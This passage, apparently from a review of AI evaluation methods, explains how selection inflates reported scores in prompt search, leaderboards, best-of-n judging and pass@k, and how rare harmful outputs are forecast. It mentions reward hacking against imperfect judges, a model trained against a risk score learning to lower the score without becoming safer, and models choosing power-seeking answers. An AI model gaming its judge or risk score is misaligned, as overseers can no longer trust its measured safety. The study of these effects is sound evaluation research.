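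Zhang and colleagues make this distinction themselves in a second analysis, which gives each method a target that matches its own rule. With these targets, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and each led to the right choice in 165 cases. But the second analysis treats the observed scores as the truth, so it can't detect any luck already in them.

Their simulations are cleaner evidence because the true scores are known. When all candidates were equally good and the benchmark had 500 tasks, the top score was too high by an average of 1.5 points with 3 candidates, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50. SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points. When two equally good systems were compared, the one with 50 candidates had a higher top score than the one with 3 candidates 94% of the time. In another simulation with 50 equally good candidates, an ordinary 95% interval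 around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time, and whenever it missed, the interval was above the true value.

SIREN doesn't repeat the search, so its guarantees apply only to the shortlist from one finished search. To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues ran a search ten times on law questions, using five different sets of search tasks. SIREN's estimate from one of these searches was 35.0%, and the prompts returned by all ten averaged 35.2%. The agreement is encouraging, but the margin of error was 2 to 3 points because there were only five sets of search tasks.

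### Keeping only apparent improvements

A search can also run as a chain, in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite only if it scores better than the current version. This acceptance step adds bias even with a single rewrite, as in the earlier example of a prompt that was truly worse by one standard error, $e$. Hu and Tang calculate that, when such a prompt appears better, the average overstatement is

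$$e\,\frac{\phi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)}\approx 1.53\,e,$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability.

Chains usually reuse the same tasks in every round, which lets luck build up. In experiments with a plan fixed in advance, Hu and Tang had Qwen models produce four rewrites per round for 20 rounds. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving GSM8K problems. When rewrites were chosen by their scores on 16 tasks, the final score on those tasks exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

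A chain's reported scores can rise steadily even when held-out accuracy does not improve. When Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, started from an already good instruction and used 16 tasks, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in the scores that GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, uses to choose its prompts. The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so this isn't evidence against its published gains. With 16 validation tasks and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA's average gains were:

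| Task | Gain on the validation tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation tasks, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. But the real gains were about the same as with 16 tasks, partly because the smaller set left enough budget for about ten times as many attempts at rewriting the prompt. A small set can therefore be good enough for finding a better prompt even if it is useless for measuring the improvement.

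None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested did better over whole runs than keeping every apparent improvement. With 16 tasks, accepting only statistically significant improvements reduced the final held-out gains on TREC by 7.4 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 12.3 points for one with 7 billion. A Bayesian rule, which used a pilot run to judge how good a typical rewrite is, finished 2.1 points lower on average, and choosing a rewrite on half of the tasks and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points lower. These last two differences were not statistically significant.

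One possible reason is that the current version's lucky score already has the same effect as a strict rule for accepting rewrites. If that score is 10 points too high on the reused tasks, a rewrite without similar luck has to be more than 10 points better to replace the current version. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data fit this explanation, but they did not isolate lock-in as the cause.

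Fresh tasks worked better for checking the final reported gain. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 tasks not used in the search removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 extra scored answers, a tenth of the 1,280 used by a search with 16 tasks. Shrinking each accepted gain needed no new tasks and also removed most of the average bias, but its average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across settings. All of these experiments used short tasks and Qwen models, so they don't show how large the bias is when agents rewrite their own tools or code.

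### Correcting a leaderboard with the m-out-of-N bootstrap

Public leaderboards often include every system's result on every task, so researchers can estimate how much luck contributed to the leader's score without running new tests. Xu and colleagues do this with the m-out-of-N bootstrap, where N is the number of tasks (written $T$ here) and $m$ is a smaller number.

An ordinary bootstrap draws $T$ tasks at random from the original $T$, with replacement, and ranks the systems again. This underestimates luck when the leaders are almost tied, because the system that was lucky on the full benchmark has an advantage in each redraw and wins more often than it would on a new set of tasks. Drawing fewer than $T$ tasks makes each redraw noisier, so the original advantage matters less and nearly equal systems change rank more often.

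For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the procedure is:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every system's result on each one. This preserves the correlation between systems.
2. Find the system with the highest score on the drawn tasks.
3. Subtract that system's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
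5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{268/500}$, or 0.73, because luck has less effect on 500 tasks than on 268.
6. Subtract the result from the published top score.

If $j_b$ is the winner of redraw $b$, $S_b$ is a score on the drawn tasks and $S$ is a score on the full benchmark, the correction after $B$ redraws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{T}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[S_b(j_b)-S(j_b)\right].$$

The same redraws give a correction for second place, third place and so on. Xu and colleagues prove that the method removes the main part of the bias as the number of tasks grows, assuming that systems are either exactly tied or clearly separated.

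The number 268 is $500^{0.9}$ rounded down. In theory, $m$ must become small relative to $T$ as the benchmark grows, but this doesn't determine the exponent. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place was 1.12 points with an exponent of 0.9 and 1.91 with 0.4. Xu and colleagues chose 0.9 before looking at the results, and of the exponents tested, it gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks they studied.

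### What the leaderboard audit found

In February 2026, SWE-bench Verified listed 173 systems, with two tied for the lead at 79.2%. The correction, averaged over the two tied places, was 0.9 points, which lowers both scores to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third-place system in 26.4%.

The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025. The median increase was 0.8 points, and 7 of the 13 increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Increases that small don't show by themselves that the new system is better. They may still be real gains, because each previous record was probably inflated too, and the correction was estimated for the leaders in 2026 rather than for each record-holder at the time.

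To show which systems the benchmark can't separate, Xu and colleagues gave each system a range containing at least 80% of its ranks across the redraws. Starting from the top, they grouped systems into tiers as long as all the ranges in a tier shared at least one rank. This put 13 of the 173 systems in the top tier, or 24 with 95% ranges.

The corrections for the top score on the 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. Here are six examples, including three domains of Tau2-Bench, a successor to τ-bench:

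| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Corrected score | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| Tau2-Bench Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

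The size of the correction depends on the leader's margin as well as the number of tasks. Telecom and Retail have the same number of tasks and systems, but the correction is 0.2 points on the one where a single system is far ahead and 2.2 points on the one where several are close.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark in half 200 times, choosing the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. The correction reduced the leader's average error across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than on the full leaderboards because each half has fewer tasks.

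They also simulated leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every system's true score. On average, the uncorrected leader scored 1.41 points too high. The errors that remained after different corrections were:

| Method | Average error | Typical size of error on one leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
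| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Shrinkage removed little of the bias, probably because the 173 systems differ so widely in ability. It estimates the spread of true scores from the whole leaderboard, so it treats most of the winner's lead over the average as real even when the top few systems are nearly tied. The methods can remove most of the average bias, but the last column shows that the winner's score on any one leaderboard remains uncertain by about 1.5 points whichever method is used.

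The bootstrap also assumes that tasks are independent draws from one population. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 software projects, and a system may do unusually well on a whole project. When Xu and colleagues let the tasks from each project vary together, the correction hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to 4. On Tau2-Bench Telecom, grouping the tasks into three types of problem raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Xu and colleagues treat both results as stress tests because estimates from so few groups are unreliable.

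### Models that never appear on the leaderboard

No correction based on published results can account for candidates that a developer tested and withheld. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received different scores, with other models ranked between them.

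If 27 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the top scorer would score about two standard errors too high. If their errors were correlated, the excess would be smaller. Some of the winner's lead may also be real, because a developer who tests many versions can find one that voters prefer. New votes after release would gradually remove the luck from the published score, but not the real advantage. Users can benefit from that advantage only if the released model is the version that won.

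### Tests with very few tasks

These studies all used ordinary benchmarks, and most of them could set aside hundreds of tasks to recheck the top scorer. A dangerous-capability test may have only a few dozen tasks, or fewer. Suppose an evaluator tries ten agent setups on 20 tasks, and each setup has a true success rate of 50%. Each score then has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 67% if the errors are independent, and about 61% if they have a correlation of 0.6.

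With so few tasks, the error in the corrections can be almost as large as the bias they are meant to remove. If the 20 tasks are split into ten for choosing the setup and ten for scoring it, the final score has a standard error of 16 points. In Hu and Tang's experiments, checks on 16 fresh tasks gave the true gain on average, but a single check was typically off by 11 to 12 points.

The leaderboard bootstrap was also unreliable with so few tasks. Xu and colleagues split the two 50-task benchmarks into halves of 25. On LiveBench instruction following, the leader scored 7.8 points too high on average, but the correction removed only 4.6. On Tau2-Bench Airline, the leader scored 4.4 points too high and the correction removed 5.9, which was 1.5 too many. An overcorrection of that size would do little harm on a public leaderboard, but in a safety test it could move a dangerous model's score below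 a capability threshold.

More attempts at the same tasks may be enough if a task closely matches the attack that worries the evaluator. If the tasks are meant to represent a wider range of attacks, the winning setup may just suit those particular tasks, and the evaluator can find that out only by testing it on new ones.

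## Experiments in which an imperfect judge picks or passes the answer

Testing on new tasks can reveal that a prompt won by luck, but not that a judge makes the same mistakes on every task. Suppose a developer generates several answers to each request, and a reward model or another language model picks the one to send. The picked answers will score well with that judge on any set of requests, partly because they are better and partly because the judge overrates them. If the developer reports the judge's scores as a gain in helpfulness or safety, the reported gain includes this overrating.

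Users get the first part if the released product makes the same selection, which it can do because the judge needs no answer key.

### A judge with random errors

The simplest model of such a judge is

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{error},$$

where quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions across the answers to one prompt. Let $r$ be the correlation between score and quality among those answers. Choosing the best of $n$ raises the average score by $\kappa_n$ of its standard deviations, where $\kappa_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. It raises true quality by only $r\kappa_n$ of quality's standard deviations:

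| | Best of 4 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the judge's score | 1.03 | 2.51 |
| Gain in true quality, r = 0.7 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
| Gain in true quality, r = 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| Gain in true quality, r = 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, when quality is normally distributed, no method of choosing among $n$ answers can raise expected quality by more than $\kappa_n$ standard deviations. The judge therefore achieves a fraction $r$ of the maximum possible gain for any $n$.

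The gap looks wider in points. If the standard deviation is 5 points for true quality and 10 for the judge's scores, then $r = 0.5$. Best of 4 raises the score by 10.3 points and quality by 2.6, while best of 100 raises the score by 25.1 and quality by 6.3. A quarter of the reported gain is real in both cases, because the real share on this scale is $r^2$, the ratio of true to total variance, as it is for a winning prompt's lead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this share for reward models.

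### Why a judge's overall correlation misleads

In this model, $r$ applies to answers to the same prompt, but developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across all prompts at once. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and its overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the gain from picking the best answer instead of a random one. GPT-5's top-scored answer was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

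Some prompts get good answers from every model, and others get poor answers from all of them. Such differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement about them raises the overall correlation but doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt, for which the correlation was only 0.27. Since little of the variance lies within prompts, that correlation contributes $\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \times 0.27$, or about 0.06, to the overall 0.47.

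The results also depend on the mix of answers. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the gain rose to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart.

Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
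|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The simple model predicts that the last two columns will be equal, and they differ by less than 6 percentage points for every judge. This is encouraging, but there are only five judges, and the reference scores are only a proxy for true quality.

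Part of the loss comes from coarse scoring. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the share of the gain it captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. But in stricter tests with four answers and a limited token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

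The four answers in the main experiment came from three Llama configurations. Developers more often choose among several answers from one model, and these may be harder to tell apart. In a pilot that used answers from one model, the judge had an overall correlation of 0.70 but captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 prompts, which is too few for a reliable figure.

### When more answers lower the true quality

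Gao and colleagues found that true quality can eventually fall as $n$ grows, whereas in the simple model it keeps rising. Human ratings were too expensive for their experiment, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller judges on its preferences. As $n$ grew, the large model's scores for the answers the smaller judges chose rose and then fell. They fitted a curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

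They think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep preferring longer answers well beyond the point where extra length helps. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows.

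Researchers usually plot these curves against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of a model's answers. It is the average, over chosen answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made them. To calculate it for best-of-n, rank all possible answers by the judge's score and let $u$ be the fraction ranked below a given answer. A single random answer has a $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ has the largest of $n$ such values, whose density is $nu^{n-1}$, so selection makes an answer $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. The average of $\ln u$ for the largest value is $-1/n$, which gives

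$$\text{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\operatorname{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0.64 for best of 4, 3.6 for best of 100 and 10.0 for best of 60,000. Earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when $n$ samples rarely include the same answer twice.

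The divergence also limits the true gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality is normally distributed, a divergence of $K$ can raise average quality by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The limit is 1.13 standard deviations for best of 4 and 2.69 for best of 100, slightly more than a perfect judge achieves. The paper also repeats Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the judge, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before.

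Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favourable to best-of-n than earlier theory, which had found it statistically poor at raising average true quality. They instead study its win rate, meaning how often people or another trusted source would prefer the chosen answer to a single answer from the same model. They prove that, with a well-chosen $n$, best-of-n comes close to the best win rate that any selection method could guarantee with an equally accurate judge.

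Their bound on how far best-of-n can fall short still has a term that grows with $n$ times the judge's error rate on pairs of ordinary answers, because best-of-n can make an answer up to $n$ times as common. For example, if 0.1% of answers have a defect and the judge scores those answers highest, best-of-100 will pick a defective answer about 9.5% of the time. Sriraman and Block show that choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the answers stops this growth. If that fraction is the top tenth, no answer becomes much more than ten times as common, however many answers the model generates.

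Win rate is a reasonable measure for a product that competes on users' preferences. It is less suitable as a safety score, because a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one each count as one loss.

For problems with a single correct answer, *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes discarding the answers a model rarely gives before applying the judge. The paper proves that the worst-case loss then stops growing with the number of samples. The method would not help on problems where the model nearly always gives the same wrong answer.

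### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Some judges, such as sets of unit tests, only pass or fail each answer. Let $f$ be the false-pass rate, the chance that a wrong answer passes. If $f$ is 1% and a model can't do a task at all, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. On 50 such tasks, the model would appear to solve about 32 under pass@100. Unlike lucky guesses, these answers are wrong, and an attacker who relied on one would fail.

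Now suppose the model succeeds on 1% of attempts and the checker passes every right answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a user who picks at random among the passing answers gets a right one. With $s = p + f(1-p)$ as the chance that an attempt passes, it is

$$\frac{p}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^n\right].$$

| Attempts | At least one passes | At least one is right | The user's pick is right |
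|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In each row, the first percentage is what an evaluator who trusts the checker would report, and the second is the true pass@k. The third is what someone with only that checker gets, and it never exceeds $p/s$, which is about 50% here.

A 1% false-pass rate distorts the score so much here because right answers are as rare as false passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of passing answers that are wrong as $f(1-p)/s$. That share is about 50% for this task but only 1% for a task the model solves half the time. False passes therefore distort scores most on the hardest tasks, where evaluators rely most on repeated attempts.

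Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of an imperfect checker on programming tasks. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker and much larger sets of tests to decide which passing programs were correct. Some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate even with unlimited attempts. False passes also became more common as attempts increased, because the models solved the easy tasks early and left the hard ones. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even when the cost of computing was ignored.

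Iyengar tested 17 models on HumanEval and found a seemingly opposite pattern. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had measured the share of *passing* programs that were wrong, which is higher for weak models because they write so many wrong programs. Strong models write fewer wrong programs, but these are probably closer to being right and so harder to catch. A checker's false-pass rate measured on one model therefore may not hold for a stronger one.

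False passes make a model look more dangerous than it is in a dangerous-capability test, but they make it look safer when a pass means the answer is harmless, because the checker then counts some harmful answers as harmless.

### Adding a second judge

AI judges often make the same mistakes, so combining their verdicts does not always help. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge's verdict with the majority of nine such verdicts raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers per question, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

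A model may be especially poor at judging its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so most of the mistakes were wrong answers that the models passed.

A judge can also share a mistake with the model it judges because both have the same misleading information. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a false statement to programming tasks without changing the hidden tests that defined success. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and a checker given the same task description wrote tests to choose one. For one Qwen model on HumanEval+, the chosen program was correct 85.8% of the time without the false statement and 72.0% with it. With the statement, 84.0% of the sets of 64 still contained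 a correct program, but the checker had written fewer tests that could expose the false statement. More tests of the same kind recovered little of the loss, while checks that did not depend on the statement recovered more.

An evaluator can therefore find out how much of a best-of-n gain is real by having a second judge score the chosen answers mixed with random answers from the same sets, all unlabeled. The second judge should come from a different model family, and human judges are better still if the evaluator can afford them. The second judge needs to make different errors from the first, but it doesn't need to be more accurate. In the earlier example, the first judge's scores showed a gain of 25.1 points from best of 100 when the real gain was 6.3. Scores from an equally noisy second judge with unrelated errors would show a gain of 6.3 on average, because its errors had no influence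 on the choice. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge's scores would show a gain of 15.7.

The evaluator must also not use the second judge's scores to choose the answers, the first judge or $n$. With a pass/fail checker, the evaluator can inspect the passing answers to each task until they find a correct one, which is often practical because few attempts at hard tasks pass. People can share a judge's errors too. Gao and colleagues point out that human raters sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want.

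## Forecasts of rare successes and failures, tested on larger samples

Luck can make the best of many scores too high, but a small test can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in 10,000. A test of 1,000 queries will contain no harmful answers about 90% of the time, yet a million queries from users will produce about 100 harmful answers. Before releasing the model, a developer wants to know how badly it will behave on the worst of those million queries. Testing a million queries in advance is often too expensive, so researchers have tried to forecast the result from smaller tests.

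### Extending a line from the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to that query shows a given behaviour. One sampled answer gives only a yes or a no, and for a well-trained model it is nearly always a no. The elicitation probability still distinguishes a query that works once in a thousand tries from one that works once in a billion. Their method uses the riskiest test queries to forecast how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be:

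1. Draw $m$ test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest counts as a one-in-1,000 score and the tenth highest as a one-in-100 score.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, $\log(\text{share of queries scoring higher}) = a\psi + b$.
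5. Extend the line to a one-in-$n$ score, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert it back into a probability.

The score maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so a forecast can never exceed 100%. Adding 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to a score halves $-\log p$, which replaces $p$ with its square root. Suppose the fitted line gives a one-in-100 query an elicitation probability of one in a million, and a one-in-1,000 query a probability of one in a thousand, which is the square root of one in a million. Each further tenfold step in rarity takes another square root, so the forecast is about 3% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 18% for the riskiest of 100,000.

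Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, because extreme value theory predicts a nearly straight line if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. They expect this behavior partly by analogy with the smooth way language models improve during training. The main evidence for the method is therefore how well its forecasts match larger samples.

### Checking the forecasts on up to 90,000 queries

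For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They repeated this on four Claude models. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to $-\log p$. Ordinary queries largely determine that fit, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten riskiest queries.

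They forecast the highest elicitation probability, the share of queries above a set elicitation probability, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when every query gets one answer. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 100,000 queries at a probability of one in 100,000 each, it is 63%. The average errors, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), were:

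| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are rough. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average Gumbel-tail error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal error hardly changed.

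An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers. A model can convey the same information in many other wordings, so the results are better evidence about whether the tail is predictable than about how often the models would give harmful help. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a key word anywhere in them. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

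They also tested a case with no attacker. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields. They then forecast the highest probability, across all these prompts, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no test prompt had reached 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

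### How ten points can mislead

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as a one-in-1,000 score, but about 10% of the time it is rarer than one in 10,000. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, an unbiased estimate of how fast scores rise has a standard error of at least a third of the true rate when it uses only ten points. In the example above, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 18% to 6% if the estimated rise beyond the one-in-1,000 query were a third too slow, and increase to 34% if it were a third too fast.

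Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this noise and two other sources of error. They prove that with ten points the noise makes the forecast too high on average, because the top scores tend to be rarer than their assigned ranks imply. That fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too high about two thirds of the time. More points reduce the noise, but the extra points come from more ordinary queries and may not lie on the same line.

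A curved tail causes the second error. The forecast will be too low if scores rise faster than the line beyond the test set, and too high if they rise more slowly. This can happen even in the Gumbel family, since the normal distribution belongs to it and has a slightly curved tail.

The third error comes from rare kinds of query. If one query in 5,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 90,000 will contain about 18. When the test contains none, the line describes only the safer queries. Drawing the line differently would not help if the common queries provide no information about the dangerous ones.

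Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a line through the top 50 of 250 prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of only 2,050 prompts. Jones and colleagues underestimated less often in their main experiment, but their queries were probably more alike, since a single instruction generated all the queries on a topic. Real users are more varied, so the lower rate may not carry over to them.

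Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until the forecast fits. On the toxic prompts, fine-tuning cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

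A developer may also want to forecast the results of trying the same task thousands of times. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured pass@k on mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of the programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the negative logarithm of pass@k fell roughly as a power of $k$, although one benchmark of formal proofs fitted this pattern poorly. When pass@k is close to 100%, its negative logarithm nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved.

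This is puzzling, because the chance of failing $k$ independent attempts at one task is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. At $p = 0.1$, the chance of failing every attempt is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. A power law falls far more slowly, dropping by the same factor each time $k$ grows tenfold.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the share of very hard tasks. After $k$ attempts, most of the unsolved tasks are those with $p$ below about $1/k$. If the share of tasks with $p$ below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, the unsolved share falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$. For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $b = 1$ and the unsolved share is exactly

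$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

or about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. With $b = 0.3$, there are many more very hard tasks, and each tenfold increase in attempts only halves the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the link also works in reverse under mild conditions, so a lasting power law implies this pattern of very hard tasks.

Their explanation also accounts for an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to get harmful answers from Llama 3 8B, the share of requests it resisted fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. Every request succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of extremely resistant requests to slow the decline.

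The exponent $b$ thus depends on the mix of tasks as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks with a wide range of difficulty. An exponent measured on one set of harmful requests may therefore not apply to another.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

An evaluator with 100 attempts per task can't use the unbiased formula for pass@1,000. The shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$ still gives an estimate, but the estimate is usually much too low because the shortcut treats every task without a success as impossible.

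Fitting a power law to the first part of the curve can err in the other direction and overestimate success. Suppose the unsolved share is $0.9/k + 0.1/k^{0.1}$, a mixture of mostly easier tasks and a few very hard ones. It falls from 100% at $k = 1$ to 17% at $k = 10$. A power law through those two points predicts that 0.5% will remain unsolved at $k = 1{,}000$, but the true figure is 5.1%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and reports that such fits sometimes predict success rates above 100%.

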